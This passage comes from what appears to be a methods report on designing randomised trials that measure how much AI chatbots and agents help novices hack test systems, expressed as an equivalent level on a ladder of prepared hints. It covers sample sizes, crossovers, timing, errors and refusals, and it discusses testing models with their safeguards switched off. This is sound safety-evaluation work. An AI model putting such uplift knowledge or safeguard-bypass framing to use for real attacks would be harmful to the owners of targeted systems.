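In the example, a normal approximation to this procedure gives an interval from about 1.3 to 3.1, close to the delta method's. Under the same approximation, about 1 per cent of the simulated results would fall below level 1, 28 per cent between levels 1 and 2, 66 per cent between levels 2 and 3, and 5 per cent above level 3. So "between levels 2 and 3" is the best single description, but a trial of this size could quite easily have put the AI between levels 1 and 2.

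Comparing the AI arm with each hint arm is a useful check. The AI arm's completion rate is 2.3 standard errors above the level 1 rate and 4.4 below the level 4 rate, so the AI probably helped more than the first hint and less than the walkthrough. But its completion rate is only 0.5 standard errors above the level 2 rate and 1.7 below the level 3 rate, and these differences are too small to distinguish it clearly from either.

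Oron and Flournoy developed formulas to use instead of the bootstrap, citing a 2011 paper by Iasonos and Ostrovnaya which argued that the bootstrap is inadequate for curves of this kind. In one of their methods, called "global", the analyst draws upper and lower confidence limits around the whole curve and finds where a horizontal line at the target response crosses them. If the line misses one of the limits, the interval has no end on that side. In simulations with five evenly spaced doses and smooth logistic curves, this method gave a finite interval in 45 per cent of runs with 20 subjects in total and 86 per cent of runs with 80.

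An interval with a missing end may be the right answer. If the data can't rule out that the AI was better than the walkthrough, the report should give the interval as, for example, "level 3.4 or higher" rather than end it at 4.

### When the hint curve is flat

Dividing by a small rise makes the result unstable. Education researchers have met this problem when expressing test results in units of time. Evans and Yuan propose such a measure in *Equivalent Years of Schooling* because policymakers have trouble interpreting standard deviations. The usual calculation divides a programme's effect by the amount students typically learn in a year. *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning*, a 2019 RAND commentary by John Pane and Matthew Baird, describes a programme that lowered 11th-grade reading scores by 0.20 standard deviations. One method converted this into a gain of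 37 years of learning, and another into a loss of 276 years.

Both calculations used the same test scores but different estimates of normal yearly growth, which was very close to zero at that age. One estimate must have been slightly below zero, since dividing a loss by it gave a positive number of years. Pane and Baird conclude that researchers should stop translating effects into units of time.

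An equivalent hint level can't reach minus 276, because any result outside the ladder is reported as "below 0" or "above 4". But the estimate can still jump where completion rates barely differ between adjacent levels. If 29 of 60 people finished at level 2 and 31 at level 3, two more successes in the AI arm could move the estimate by a whole level. Reports should therefore always include the completion rates, so that readers can see how small the difference between the two levels is.

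Sometimes the whole curve is flat. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (2020) compares a training programme with cash grants of several sizes. The researchers could not detect a change in effect with grant size for any of the 17 outcomes, and more than half of the estimated slopes were negative. They suspect that even the smallest grants were above the point where more money made a meaningful difference. Results did clearly differ by grant size in their earlier study, where the main grants averaged $84 and the large one was $532.

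Something similar could happen with hints if the task depends on one insight and level 1 already reveals it. Suppose 20 per cent finish with no hint, about 60 per cent at each of levels 1 to 4, and 60 per cent with AI. The AI then matches all four levels, and averaging them to get "level 2.5" would be meaningless. The researchers can say instead that the AI helped about as much as being told the goal and where to look, and that more detail would not have helped.

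### When a higher level does worse

A small fall between two levels is often due to chance. Suppose the rates in the five hint arms are 20, 30, 50, 40 and 85 per cent, and the rate in the AI arm is again 50 per cent. A line joining the hint results crosses 50 per cent at level 2 and again at about level 3.2, so the AI arm has two equivalent hint levels. With 60 people per arm, the 10-point fall from level 2 to level 3 is about 1.1 standard errors, which would not be surprising even if the two hints worked equally well.

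The usual remedy is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. Here it replaces the 50 per cent at level 2 and the 40 per cent at level 3 with their average, 45 per cent. The curve is flat from level 2 to level 3 and rises to 85 per cent at level 4, so it reaches 50 per cent at about level 3.1. If the AI arm had finished at exactly 45 per cent, every level from 2 to 3 would have matched.

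Oron and Flournoy dislike these flat stretches because researchers generally believe that a higher dose has at least a slightly larger effect. Their centred version replaces the two points with one midway between them, at level 2.5 and 45 per cent. The line from there to the walkthrough reaches 50 per cent at about level 2.7. In their simulations with smooth curves, the centred version cut the mean squared error of the estimated dose by 40 to 50 per cent when the two methods gave different answers.

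That advantage may not carry over to hints, because the curve for a hint ladder could easily be shaped like a staircase, as it was on average for Liu and colleagues' AI agents on company networks. Oron and Flournoy also tested staircase curves, which they consider rare in drug studies, and found that the centred version helped little and did slightly worse in the largest samples. Their intervals were also too narrow on these curves. With 80 subjects, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true dose in only 69 to 74 per cent of runs.

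The same data can give 2.0, 2.7, 3.1 or 3.2, depending on the method. The researchers should choose the method before they see the results. They should also report the interval, which in this example includes all four numbers.

If the fall is too large to be due to chance, smoothing it would hide a real problem. Perhaps the level 3 hint misleads people, as some vague hints misled Xiao and colleagues' programming students. In that case, an equivalent level isn't worth calculating for the task. The researchers can still report how AI compared with each hint arm, but should say which hint failed.

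### When AI is outside the ladder

If more people finish with AI than with the walkthrough, the equivalent level is "above 4". No hint is more complete than the full solution, so a level of 4.5, which extending the last segment of the line would give for an AI arm in which 95 per cent of people finished, would not correspond to any possible hint.

This result may be common with current agents. Sperisen and colleagues gave the tasks from RAND's trial to Claude Code, a coding agent, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and all the tasks cost less than $20 in model fees. A novice with such an agent mainly has to install it and keep it running, while a novice with a walkthrough has to type the commands, notice errors and finish in time. The novice with the agent would probably do better on those tasks, but this is a guess, because Sperisen and colleagues did not test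 novices with walkthroughs.

A result of "above 4" doesn't show how far above, so the trial needs another outcome to measure that. Completion times may still differ between the two arms, or a longer task may leave enough failures in the walkthrough arm for a difference to appear. If nearly everyone finishes with level 3, with the walkthrough and with AI, completion rates can't rank the three, and researchers can only report the effect of AI as "level 3 or higher".

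The AI arm may also do worse than the arm with no hints. Refusals and wrong answers take up time, so AI could make some people less likely to finish. But if 9 of 60 people finish with AI and 12 of 60 finish without any help, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers could then report the result as "at or below level 0, with no clear evidence of harm".

### Reading the level from time

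Officials may care about speed as well as success, since a slow attacker is easier to catch. An obvious approach is to compare the average times of the people who finished, but this can badly mislead. The next table adds invented times to the first example:

| Arm | Finished in 8 hours | Average time of those who finished | Average time if non-finishers count as 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 20% | 5.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
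| Level 1 | 30% | 5.0 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Level 2 | 45% | 4.0 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Level 3 | 65% | 3.2 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Level 4 | 85% | 2.6 hours | 3.4 hours |
| AI | 50% | 2.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

Among those who finished, people with AI were faster than people with the walkthrough, which would put AI above level 4. But many more people finished with the walkthrough, probably including some slow workers who would have failed with AI. Their long times make the walkthrough look slower, while people who failed with AI are left out of the comparison.

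The last column includes everyone. By that measure the AI lies between levels 2 and 3:

2 + (6.2 − 5.2) / (6.2 − 4.9) ≈ 2.8

This is somewhat higher than the 2.25 for completion, because the people who finished with AI did so quickly. A report can give both, but the average depends on the time limit, since non-finishers would count as 12 hours in a 12-hour trial.

Aguirre and colleagues also reported speed-ups only for people who completed a challenge. If AI helped weaker people finish, finishers with and without AI were not comparable, and the true effect on speed could be larger or smaller than reported.

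Medians avoid the problem only when at least half of every arm finishes, and in the example most people at levels 0, 1 and 2 never do. Another option is to compare the shares who had finished by a time that matters, such as two hours. Suppose that by then 5, 10, 20, 40 and 65 per cent of people had finished at hint levels 0 to 4 respectively, and 40 per cent had finished in the AI arm. The AI would match level 3 at two hours and level 2.25 at eight. That would suggest that it helps some people finish quickly but does less for those who are still stuck later.

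### Reading the level stage by stage

In a long attack, the AI may be good at one stage and poor at another. Suppose a different trial has 100 people per arm and a task with three stages. This table gives the invented share of each whole arm that had completed each stage by the end:

| Stage | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | AI | Equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
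| Find the weakness | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 3 |
| Break in | 30% | 42% | 58% | 75% | 90% | 58% | 2 |
| Reach a second machine | 20% | 30% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 30% | 1 |

An AI could help people find the weakness as much as a level 3 hint would, but by the end of the attack help them no more than a level 1 hint. RAND found that AI helped novices most with the first questions, which would be consistent with this pattern, but fixed hints might also help most at the start. Only a trial with hint arms could show whether the AI's help had weakened relative to hints.

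Averaging the three levels would give 2, but this would hide the decline and treat the levels as equally spaced. If the danger comes from completing the whole attack, the last row matters most. The other rows are more useful to a developer deciding which kind of help to restrict.

The last stage should be judged by everyone assigned to each arm, because random assignment made the whole arms comparable, but not the groups who got through the first two stages. If only the people who broke in are counted, the AI seems to do harm at the last stage. With AI, 30 of 58 (52 per cent) went on to reach the second machine, compared with 20 of 30 (67 per cent) with no hint. But the 30 who broke in without help were probably unusually skilled, while the 58 who broke in with AI included many who would not have got that far alone.

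The shares of the whole arm avoid that mistake, but they combine the effects of the help people got at every stage up to that point. The 30 per cent in the last row therefore doesn't show how useful the AI's advice about the second machine was. To measure that separately, the researchers could give each stage its own time limit and then move everyone on, supplying whatever password or access the next stage requires. Everyone would attempt the last stage, so the researchers could compare whole arms there too. People would still carry over what they had learned earlier. To remove that effect, a trial would have to randomise new people at the start of the stage.

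### Comparing groups of participants

Novices and experienced people need separate hint curves, which can change how their uplift should be interpreted. Without these curves, for example, RAND's gains of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants might suggest that AI gave novices much better help.

Suppose, however, that a level 2 hint raised novices from 20 to 38 per cent and technical participants from 80 to 85. The AI would then have helped both groups as much as a level 2 hint. Technical participants would have gained fewer points because fewer of them needed any help. If level 2 instead raised technical participants from 80 to 92 per cent, the AI would have helped them less than a level 2 hint. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from the AI's percentage-point gains alone.

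### Writing the result down

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template sentence for reporting results. The template has places for the population and task, the AI condition, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison group and the study period, and ends by limiting how far the finding applies. A claim that doesn't fit the template typically goes further than the evidence.

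The guidelines also recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. In the first example, the 30-point gain over no hint meets this threshold, with p below 0.001. The 5-point gap between AI and a level 2 hint has a p-value of about 0.6, which does not justify a headline saying that AI "beats" a level 2 hint.

An equivalent hint level needs a little more than the template provides. "Level 2" means nothing to someone who hasn't seen the ladder, so the sentence should say what the neighbouring hints contained and how many people finished with them. For the first example, with the web shop as the task, it could read:

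"Novices had eight hours to break into a test web shop. Access to chatbot X (version 2) raised the completion rate from 20 per cent with the internet alone to 50 per cent (a difference of 30 points, 95 per cent interval 14 to 46). This places the chatbot's help between a hint naming the weakness (level 2, 45 per cent) and one explaining how to exploit it (level 3, 65 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the equivalent hint level runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Other tasks, users and AI systems would need their own comparison."

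## Choosing the arms and the number of participants

Every hint arm adds a point to the scale but leaves fewer participants for the other arms. Even with 360 novices, the worked example could only place the AI between levels 1.3 and 3.1. Most research teams will have fewer participants, so they have to decide which comparisons to leave out.

### What the decision requires

An official deciding whether a company may release a new model needs to know what the model would add to the resources attackers already have. Measuring this requires a comparison with an internet-only control.

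Hint arms can't replace the internet-only control, because an AI that matches a hint may help a lot or very little. If 20 per cent of novices finish with the internet alone and 45 per cent with a level 2 hint, an AI that matches the hint more than doubles the success rate. If 43 per cent finish with the internet alone, the same AI adds only 2 percentage points. The hint arms have the same internet access, so the control group also serves as level 0 of the hint ladder.

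It is harder to decide whether "what attackers already have" should include older AI models. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another paper based on the interviews with 16 practitioners, reports that the right control depends on the research question and the threshold of interest. For a decision about one new model, last year's model may well be the realistic alternative. But if researchers compare each release only with the one before, every increase can look small while the total grows large, which one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. A control without AI avoids this problem, and so does a hint ladder, because the information in its hints stays the same from year to year.

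Another practitioner complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A trial with ordinary novices measures only their current performance. Running the AI without a person gives some idea of how well practiced users would do.

### Running the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. They also propose dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. A result above 1 means people with AI performed better than either did alone.

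If an agent finishes 95 per cent of its runs alone but only 50 per cent of novices finish with it, the novices aren't benefiting from much of its ability. Uplift could then rise quickly as people get used to the tool or the company makes it easier to install. If the agent finishes only 10 per cent of its runs alone and 50 per cent of novices still finish with it, the novices are contributing something important. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI often approached or exceeded the accuracy of AI alone.

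This condition is cheap because it needs no participants. At the model fees Sperisen and colleagues paid, running all of RAND's tasks 50 times would cost under $1,000. That many runs would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a completion rate near 50 per cent.

Researchers need to repeat the runs. Yu and colleagues report one autonomous run, so readers can't tell how much its score owed to luck. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 without hints solved 28 per cent of the web tasks in at least one of three attempts, but an average of 16 per cent per attempt. Participants usually get one session, so the per-attempt average is the fairer comparison.

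Every run also needs a fresh copy of the target. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier, which made the run faster and less costly. If participants had a chatbot, researchers must add software that lets it run commands before it can attempt the task alone, so the AI-alone result is for a somewhat different tool from the one participants used.

### Three possible trials

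The smallest useful trial has three arms: the internet alone, one middle hint level, and AI. It can show whether AI helped more or less than that hint, but if AI helped more, researchers can't tell whether it was slightly better than the hint or as good as the full solution.

A full ladder, with levels 0 to 4 and AI, has six arms. A compromise would add only a walkthrough arm to the smallest trial. The table shows what each design would give with RAND's 157 participants.

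| Design | Arms | People per arm | Margin on one arm's completion rate | Margin on the difference between two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Internet only, level 2, AI | 52 | 14 points | 19 points |
| Minimal plus walkthrough | Internet only, level 2, walkthrough, AI | 39 | 16 points | 22 points |
| Ladder without level 1 | Internet only, levels 2 and 3, walkthrough, AI | 31 | 18 points | 25 points |
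| Full ladder | Levels 0 to 4, AI | 26 | 19 points | 27 points |

These are 95 per cent margins for completion rates near 50 per cent, where they are widest. For the five-arm trial, the margin on one arm is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) = 0.176

or about 18 points. The uncertainty in two arms combines, so the margin on their difference is √2 times as large. With 31 people per arm, the true completion rates would have to be about 34 points apart, such as 33 and 67 per cent, for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Neighbouring hint levels will rarely be that far apart.

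The minimal trial is the most precise, but if almost nobody finishes in any of its arms, its results can't show whether the help was poor or the task was impossible. A walkthrough arm would settle this, and it can be smaller than the others. If 17 of 20 people finish with the walkthrough, the 95 per cent interval is about 64 to 95 per cent, which is enough to show that most people can do the task with it. If none of the 20 finish, the true rate is probably below 14 per cent.

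With 20 people in the walkthrough arm, RAND's other 137 participants could be split into three arms of about 46. The margin of error for each of those three arms would be 14.5 points instead of 13.6. That is a small loss of precision, and this design is probably the best of these for a trial of this size. But 20 people would be too few to show how close AI comes to the walkthrough, so a team that expects its AI to help about as much as the walkthrough should make that arm larger.

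### Showing that AI is as good as a hint

In the worked example, the 5-point gap between AI and the level 2 hint was far from significant. This doesn't show that the two are equally helpful, because the margin of error on the difference was about 18 points.

To claim that AI is at least about as good as the hint, researchers must first decide how large a shortfall they would accept. They then have to show that the true shortfall is smaller. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority trial. The approximate number of people needed in each arm is

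n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true completion rates, and δ is the acceptable shortfall. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly making the claim to 2.5 per cent when the true shortfall is δ. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of making the claim if the assumed rates are right.

Suppose both true rates are 45 per cent and the acceptable shortfall is 10 points. The first part of the formula comes to 7.85, and the part in square brackets to 0.495. So n is 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 people per arm.

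This number depends heavily on the assumption that the two rates are equal. If the true rate with AI were 50 per cent, about 175 people per arm would be enough. If it were 40 per cent, the trial would need more than 1,500 per arm, because the true shortfall would be half the limit.

The acceptable shortfall must also be smaller than the benefit of the hint. If 40 per cent finish with the internet alone and 45 per cent with the hint, an AI that adds nothing has a shortfall of 5 points and could pass a test that allows 10. This is another reason to keep the internet-only control. In the worked example, 20 per cent finish with the internet alone, so the hint adds 25 points, and an AI that falls short by less than 10 must add more than 15. The minimal trial, with 52 people per arm, would be too small to be useful here. For an 80 per cent chance of success, it would have to allow a shortfall of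 27 points, which is more than the hint adds.

A developer may want to make the opposite claim, that its AI is no more than 10 points better than a weak hint. The same formula applies with the roles reversed, but a different error matters most. Researchers looking for risk should worry more about failing to notice that AI is as good as a strong hint. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least 95 per cent power for studies of harmful uplift, which would raise the 390 to about 640. For a developer trying to show that its AI is safe, the worse error is making that claim wrongly, so the 2.5 per cent should be lowered.

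When a result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is within a chosen margin either way. Showing that results with AI and with the hint are within 10 points of each other would take about 520 people per arm at 80 per cent power.

Few teams can recruit on this scale. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of ordinary size should report where the AI falls among the hint levels, with an interval around that estimate, and should not claim that the AI is equivalent to any one level.

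### Giving each person two tasks

Researchers can recruit many fewer participants by using a crossover design, in which each person does one task with AI and a matched task with the hint. This design compares people with themselves, so lasting differences in skill largely cancel out.

Suppose again that 45 per cent finish in each condition, and that a person's two results have a correlation of 0.5. About 33 per cent of people will then finish both tasks, 43 per cent neither, 12 per cent only the one with AI, and 12 per cent only the one with the hint. Only the people who finish exactly one task, 24.75 per cent before rounding, affect the estimated difference, so 0.2475 replaces 0.495 in the formula. The trial then needs 7.85 × 0.2475 / 0.01, or about 195 people in total, compared with 780 in two separate arms.

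Testing each participant twice accounts for two-thirds of the 585 participants saved, and the correlation accounts for the rest. If the correlation were only 0.2, the trial would need about 310 people. Some participants also won't return for the second task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 25 of 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. At the same rate of loss, a team would have to recruit about 235 people to get 195 complete pairs.

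The tasks need to rotate as well as the help, because people may improve with practice or get tired, and one task may be easier than the other. Four equal groups, assigned at random, can balance both:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task A with AI | Task B with hint |
| 2 | Task B with AI | Task A with hint |
| 3 | Task A with hint | Task B with AI |
| 4 | Task B with hint | Task A with AI |

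IARPA (2025), an American intelligence research agency, describes an experiment in which 34 people attacked a simulated network in two one-hour sessions. In one session, the network contained a trigger meant to exploit a bias in the attacker's judgement. The order of the sessions was pseudo-random, and the missions differed to limit how much people benefited from what they had learned in the first.

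#### When the first task teaches the second

Balancing the order doesn't remove the effects of learning if one kind of help teaches more than the other. This problem, called carryover, is especially serious for walkthroughs. Suppose 85 per cent of people finish a task with a walkthrough and 50 per cent with AI, but 70 per cent finish with AI if they followed a walkthrough on the first task. Half of the AI results come from people who had the walkthrough first, so the overall AI rate will be 60 per cent. The measured gap between AI and the walkthrough shrinks from 35 points to 25 because these people used what they had learned from the walkthrough when they worked with AI.

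Drug trials deal with carryover by waiting until the first drug has left the body. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) describes a 30-minute break between conditions for the same purpose, but warns that researchers usually don't know beforehand how long the break must be. A break probably won't help much with hacking skills, because someone who learned how to scan a server's ports on Monday will still know how on Friday.

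Carryover is also hard to detect from the data afterwards. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) explains that when a crossover has as many sessions as treatments, carryover can be impossible to separate from other effects of the order. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) found that many papers in that field don't mention carryover. It recommends linear mixed models, which can estimate the effects of treatment, session and individual together, but researchers still have to specify what kind of carryover to look for.

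Analysing only the first session, before any carryover can occur, gives a partial check. With 195 people, this leaves about 97 in each condition and a margin of error of 14 points on the difference, so it would detect only severe carryover.

A better precaution is to choose tasks that need different techniques, although this makes it harder to match their difficulty. Walkthroughs should have a separate arm of people who do nothing else. Crossovers suit experienced hackers better than beginners. Experienced hackers vary more and are harder to recruit, so there is more to gain from comparing each person with themselves, and they have less to learn from a single hint. A beginner may learn half of what the second task requires by doing the first.

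#### Adding AI halfway through

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used a crossover that ran in only one direction. Non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans. The crossover group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. Two other groups each took part for one day, a control-only group without the model and a treatment-only group with it.

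Comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who planned without the model on the first day gives a fair estimate of how much the model helps people who have it from the start. The crossover group's improvement is harder to interpret, because people might improve a plan on a second day without any new help. If the control-only group had also come back to revise their plans, Gupta and colleagues could have subtracted that group's improvement from the crossover group's.

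A hacking trial could use this design to study people who are already stuck, if some of them continue with the internet alone while others get AI or a hint. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the AI hour always came second, so no group continued with the internet alone.

### Balancing skill across the arms

Random assignment balances skill only on average. Suppose half of the 157 participants are novices and each of the five arms has about 31 people. The share of novices could easily differ by 13 percentage points between two arms. If technical participants finish 40 points more often than novices, that difference would shift the comparison by about 5 points, as much as the gap between AI and level 2 in the worked example.

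The usual remedy is to test people's skill first and randomise novices and technical participants separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends doing this in blocks when a trial has fewer than 500 people. With four equal arms, for example, two of every eight novices who join would go to each arm. The paper also recommends measuring experience with AI, since a skilled hacker may be bad at using a chatbot. Yu and colleagues matched their pairs mainly on penetration testing experience and secondarily on AI experience. The same method in a trial with four arms would use sets of four similar people.

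Balancing novices and technical participants across the arms takes far fewer people than comparing how much AI helps each group. Five arms with half of RAND's participants would have about 16 people each and a margin of about 25 points. To compare the groups, researchers have to subtract one group's uplift from the other's. Each uplift is estimated from half the people, so its variance is twice that of the overall uplift, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference in uplift therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size.

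Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives some reason to expect such a difference. It describes a contest with 958 human teams and 120 AI-agent teams, in which the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. Nobody assigned these teams at random. A small research team that can study only one population should probably recruit only from the one that matters for the decision.

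### Choosing tasks that some people can finish

The number of people a trial needs also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose AI doubles the odds of finishing, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent level. If 20 per cent finish without AI, about 33 per cent will finish with it, and the trial needs about 170 people per arm. If only 2 per cent finish without AI, about 4 per cent will finish with it, and the trial needs roughly 1,200 per arm. If 98 per cent finish without AI, the trial needs about 2,400 per arm.

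Yet Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend tasks that very few or none of the control group can complete. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, one of the five with only the internet completed all three days' work, compared with three of the five who also had ChatGPT. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. When most controls can complete a task, there is little room to measure a benefit from AI. However, experts helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably made this task look easier than it was.

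The Los Alamos team's recommendation that few controls should finish is sound only if people with good help can finish. In the biology trial with 153 beginners, few people finished in either group. Its designers expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence of tasks, in which case about 75 people per arm would have given 90 per cent power. Expert advice and pilot testing had suggested that the work would be easier than it was. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

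A hint trial therefore needs a task that few participants complete with the internet alone and most complete with the walkthrough. The worked example's rates of 20 and 85 per cent would be close to ideal. Researchers need to try the task on people to learn these rates, because an AI agent's success rate is a poor forecast of a novice's. But they can first use agents to find broken machines and unintended shortcuts, as one practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues.

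If a task is too easy, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a shorter time limit or deliberate obstacles, such as mislabelled samples, that the control group would find hard to diagnose. A shorter limit is reasonable, as long as people with the walkthrough can still finish. The obstacles are riskier, because if designers choose them on the grounds that AI can solve them and the control group can't, they have partly decided the result in advance.

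It is safer to include several tasks of different difficulty and to divide long ones into segments that everyone attempts. In the biology trial, 55 per cent of the control group and 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, which made that task far more informative than the full sequence. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

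For current agents, the greater risk is a ceiling effect. Sperisen and colleagues expect CTF tasks to become too easy to distinguish between strong systems, and they recommend exercises with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. These exercises would be more realistic, but hint ladders for them would be harder to write, because a fixed list of commands may stop working once a defender reacts.

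Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these trials shouldn't aim for statistical power at all, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer detailed observation of how people use AI and where they go wrong. Observation is probably the best use of ten volunteers. It revealed, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press red buttons that didn't exist. But the claim that AI help is "as good as a level 2 hint" is about completion rates, and only a trial with enough people can support it.

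### What to register in advance

A full ladder allows five comparisons between AI and the other arms, and several outcomes and skill groups could turn these into dozens. Some would look impressive by chance. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should therefore register one main comparison and the order of the rest. For the minimal trial with a walkthrough arm, the order could be:

1. More people finish with AI than with the internet alone.
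2. More people finish with the level 2 hint than with the internet alone.
3. The completion rate with AI is less than 10 points below the rate with the level 2 hint.

The researchers test the claims in order and stop at the first one they can't support, which keeps the chance of making any false claim at the level set for a single test. With a full ladder, they can work upwards from level 1 in the same way. In a trial of 157 people, they will usually stop before the third claim, but they can still report every completion rate with its interval.

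Researchers disagree about how strict the tests should be. The 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines* is partly meant to keep early false positives from misleading a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger, and advise against correcting for multiple comparisons so severely that the correction hides one. The stricter threshold would raise the number of people per arm from 390 to about 660, or to about 980 with 95 per cent power. A sensible compromise is to use the strict threshold for headline claims and report every sign of danger with its uncorrected p-value and interval.

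The registered plan should also specify the hint levels, the acceptable shortfall, the time limit, the method for calculating an equivalent level, and any skill groups the researchers intend to compare. It should specify what they will do if participants in the walkthrough arm finish a task no more often than those in the internet-only arm. The ladder has then failed on that task, and the researchers should report the completion rates without an equivalent level.

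Publishing the whole plan would give participants the solutions. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register with independent reviewers, mainly to keep dangerous methods secret. For a hint trial, such a register could also hold the exact text of every hint until the last participant has finished.

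## Where AI help and prepared hints differ

Everyone in a hint arm gets the same text, written by someone who knows the answer. AI help depends on what the participant asks, and the AI may give a wrong answer or refuse to help. It can also answer follow-up questions and even carry out the attack.

These differences don't invalidate an equivalent hint level, which means only that the same share of people would finish. The AI arm's completion rate already includes the effect of every error and refusal. But two arms can reach the same rate in different ways. In the worked example, 20 per cent of novices finished with no hint and 85 per cent with the walkthrough. If an AI gave half its users the complete solution and the other half nothing useful, about 52 per cent would finish. That rate corresponds to level 2.4, although nobody got anything like a level 2 hint. If a new version gave everyone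 the complete solution, completion would rise to 85 per cent.

Anyone applying the result to other users or to the next model therefore needs to know which differences mattered in the trial and whether each one raised or lowered the level.

### Errors

Wrong answers lower the AI's equivalent level, because people lose time on them. Some of the best evidence comes from reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 novices and 24 experts for a total of 109 hours. Each person analysed two programs, one of them, chosen at random, with AI features in the analysis software. The participants then explained in writing how to get the flag. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent.

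AI raised the novices' score per minute by about 98 per cent, while the experts gained little. The 98 per cent may be too high, because the paper gives the novices' rate as 0.07 points a minute with AI but gives their rate without it as 0.04 in one place and 0.06 in another. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4o. Still, if hints had helped both groups, the same AI would have matched a fairly strong hint for novices but only one of the weakest for experts.

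The averages don't show that three participants reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in how a program handles memory, that did not exist. In each case, the AI had suggested it when asked to look for vulnerabilities, and the participant spent more than three times the average time on that part of the program. People who used the vulnerability feature more also tended to understand less. The AI may have caused this, or people who were already confused may have used the feature more, just as people who are stuck take more hints.

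Ten of the explanations written with AI contained a misunderstanding, and so did ten of those written without it. Counting the errors in the AI's answers would therefore overstate how much they lower participants' performance, because some participants would have made mistakes anyway.

A better measurement is the time participants lose to wrong instructions. Someone who knows the walkthrough can mark each one in the transcripts and record how long the participant followed it. Researchers can also ask the model each of the participants' questions several more times to find out how often it answers wrongly. If one answer in five to a key question leads to a dead end, a more reliable version could reach a higher level without any new knowledge of hacking.

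### Refusals

Refusals also lower the level of help. Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial had requests refused, but how often this happens depends partly on the user. Tang and colleagues gave 41 contestants in a 24-hour competition access to a chat assistant and analysed 2,299 messages. People with little experience of AI received 91 per cent of the refusals. One participant, for example, had asked outright for a target's social security number. Autonomous agents running on the same models didn't have the same trouble.

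To test the effect of refusals, researchers can add a second AI arm that uses the same model with its safeguards switched off, though this needs the developer's cooperation. Excluding participants who met refusals would not isolate the effect, because someone who words one request badly will probably word others badly too.

Suppose AI help matches level 1 with the safeguards and level 3 without them. The developer could fairly report level 1 as the help that ordinary users get today. An official deciding how strong the safeguards need to be should look at level 3, because people would get that much help if someone published a reliable way around the safeguards.

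### Questions and follow-ups

A level 2 hint names the weakness for everybody in the arm, whereas a chatbot may name it only for people who ask the right question or paste in the right evidence. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, people with more experience using AI on security problems succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for the others.

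Some of the weakest players repeatedly pasted in the whole challenge without adding anything, hoping that the next answer would be right. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping". It worked 13 per cent of the time, about half the usual success rate for inexperienced users. These habits were not randomly assigned, and people who ask good questions may also be better at hacking. But if the habits themselves partly caused the low success rate, the AI's level was lower than the same model could have reached with better questions.

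Basque and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between people's experience with AI and how well they understood the programs. This may be because participants mostly clicked buttons that sent prompts the researchers had written, and used the free chat in only 75 of 1,517 interactions. Prewritten prompts can reduce the effect of bad questions, but the trial then tests a different product from the one most attackers would use.

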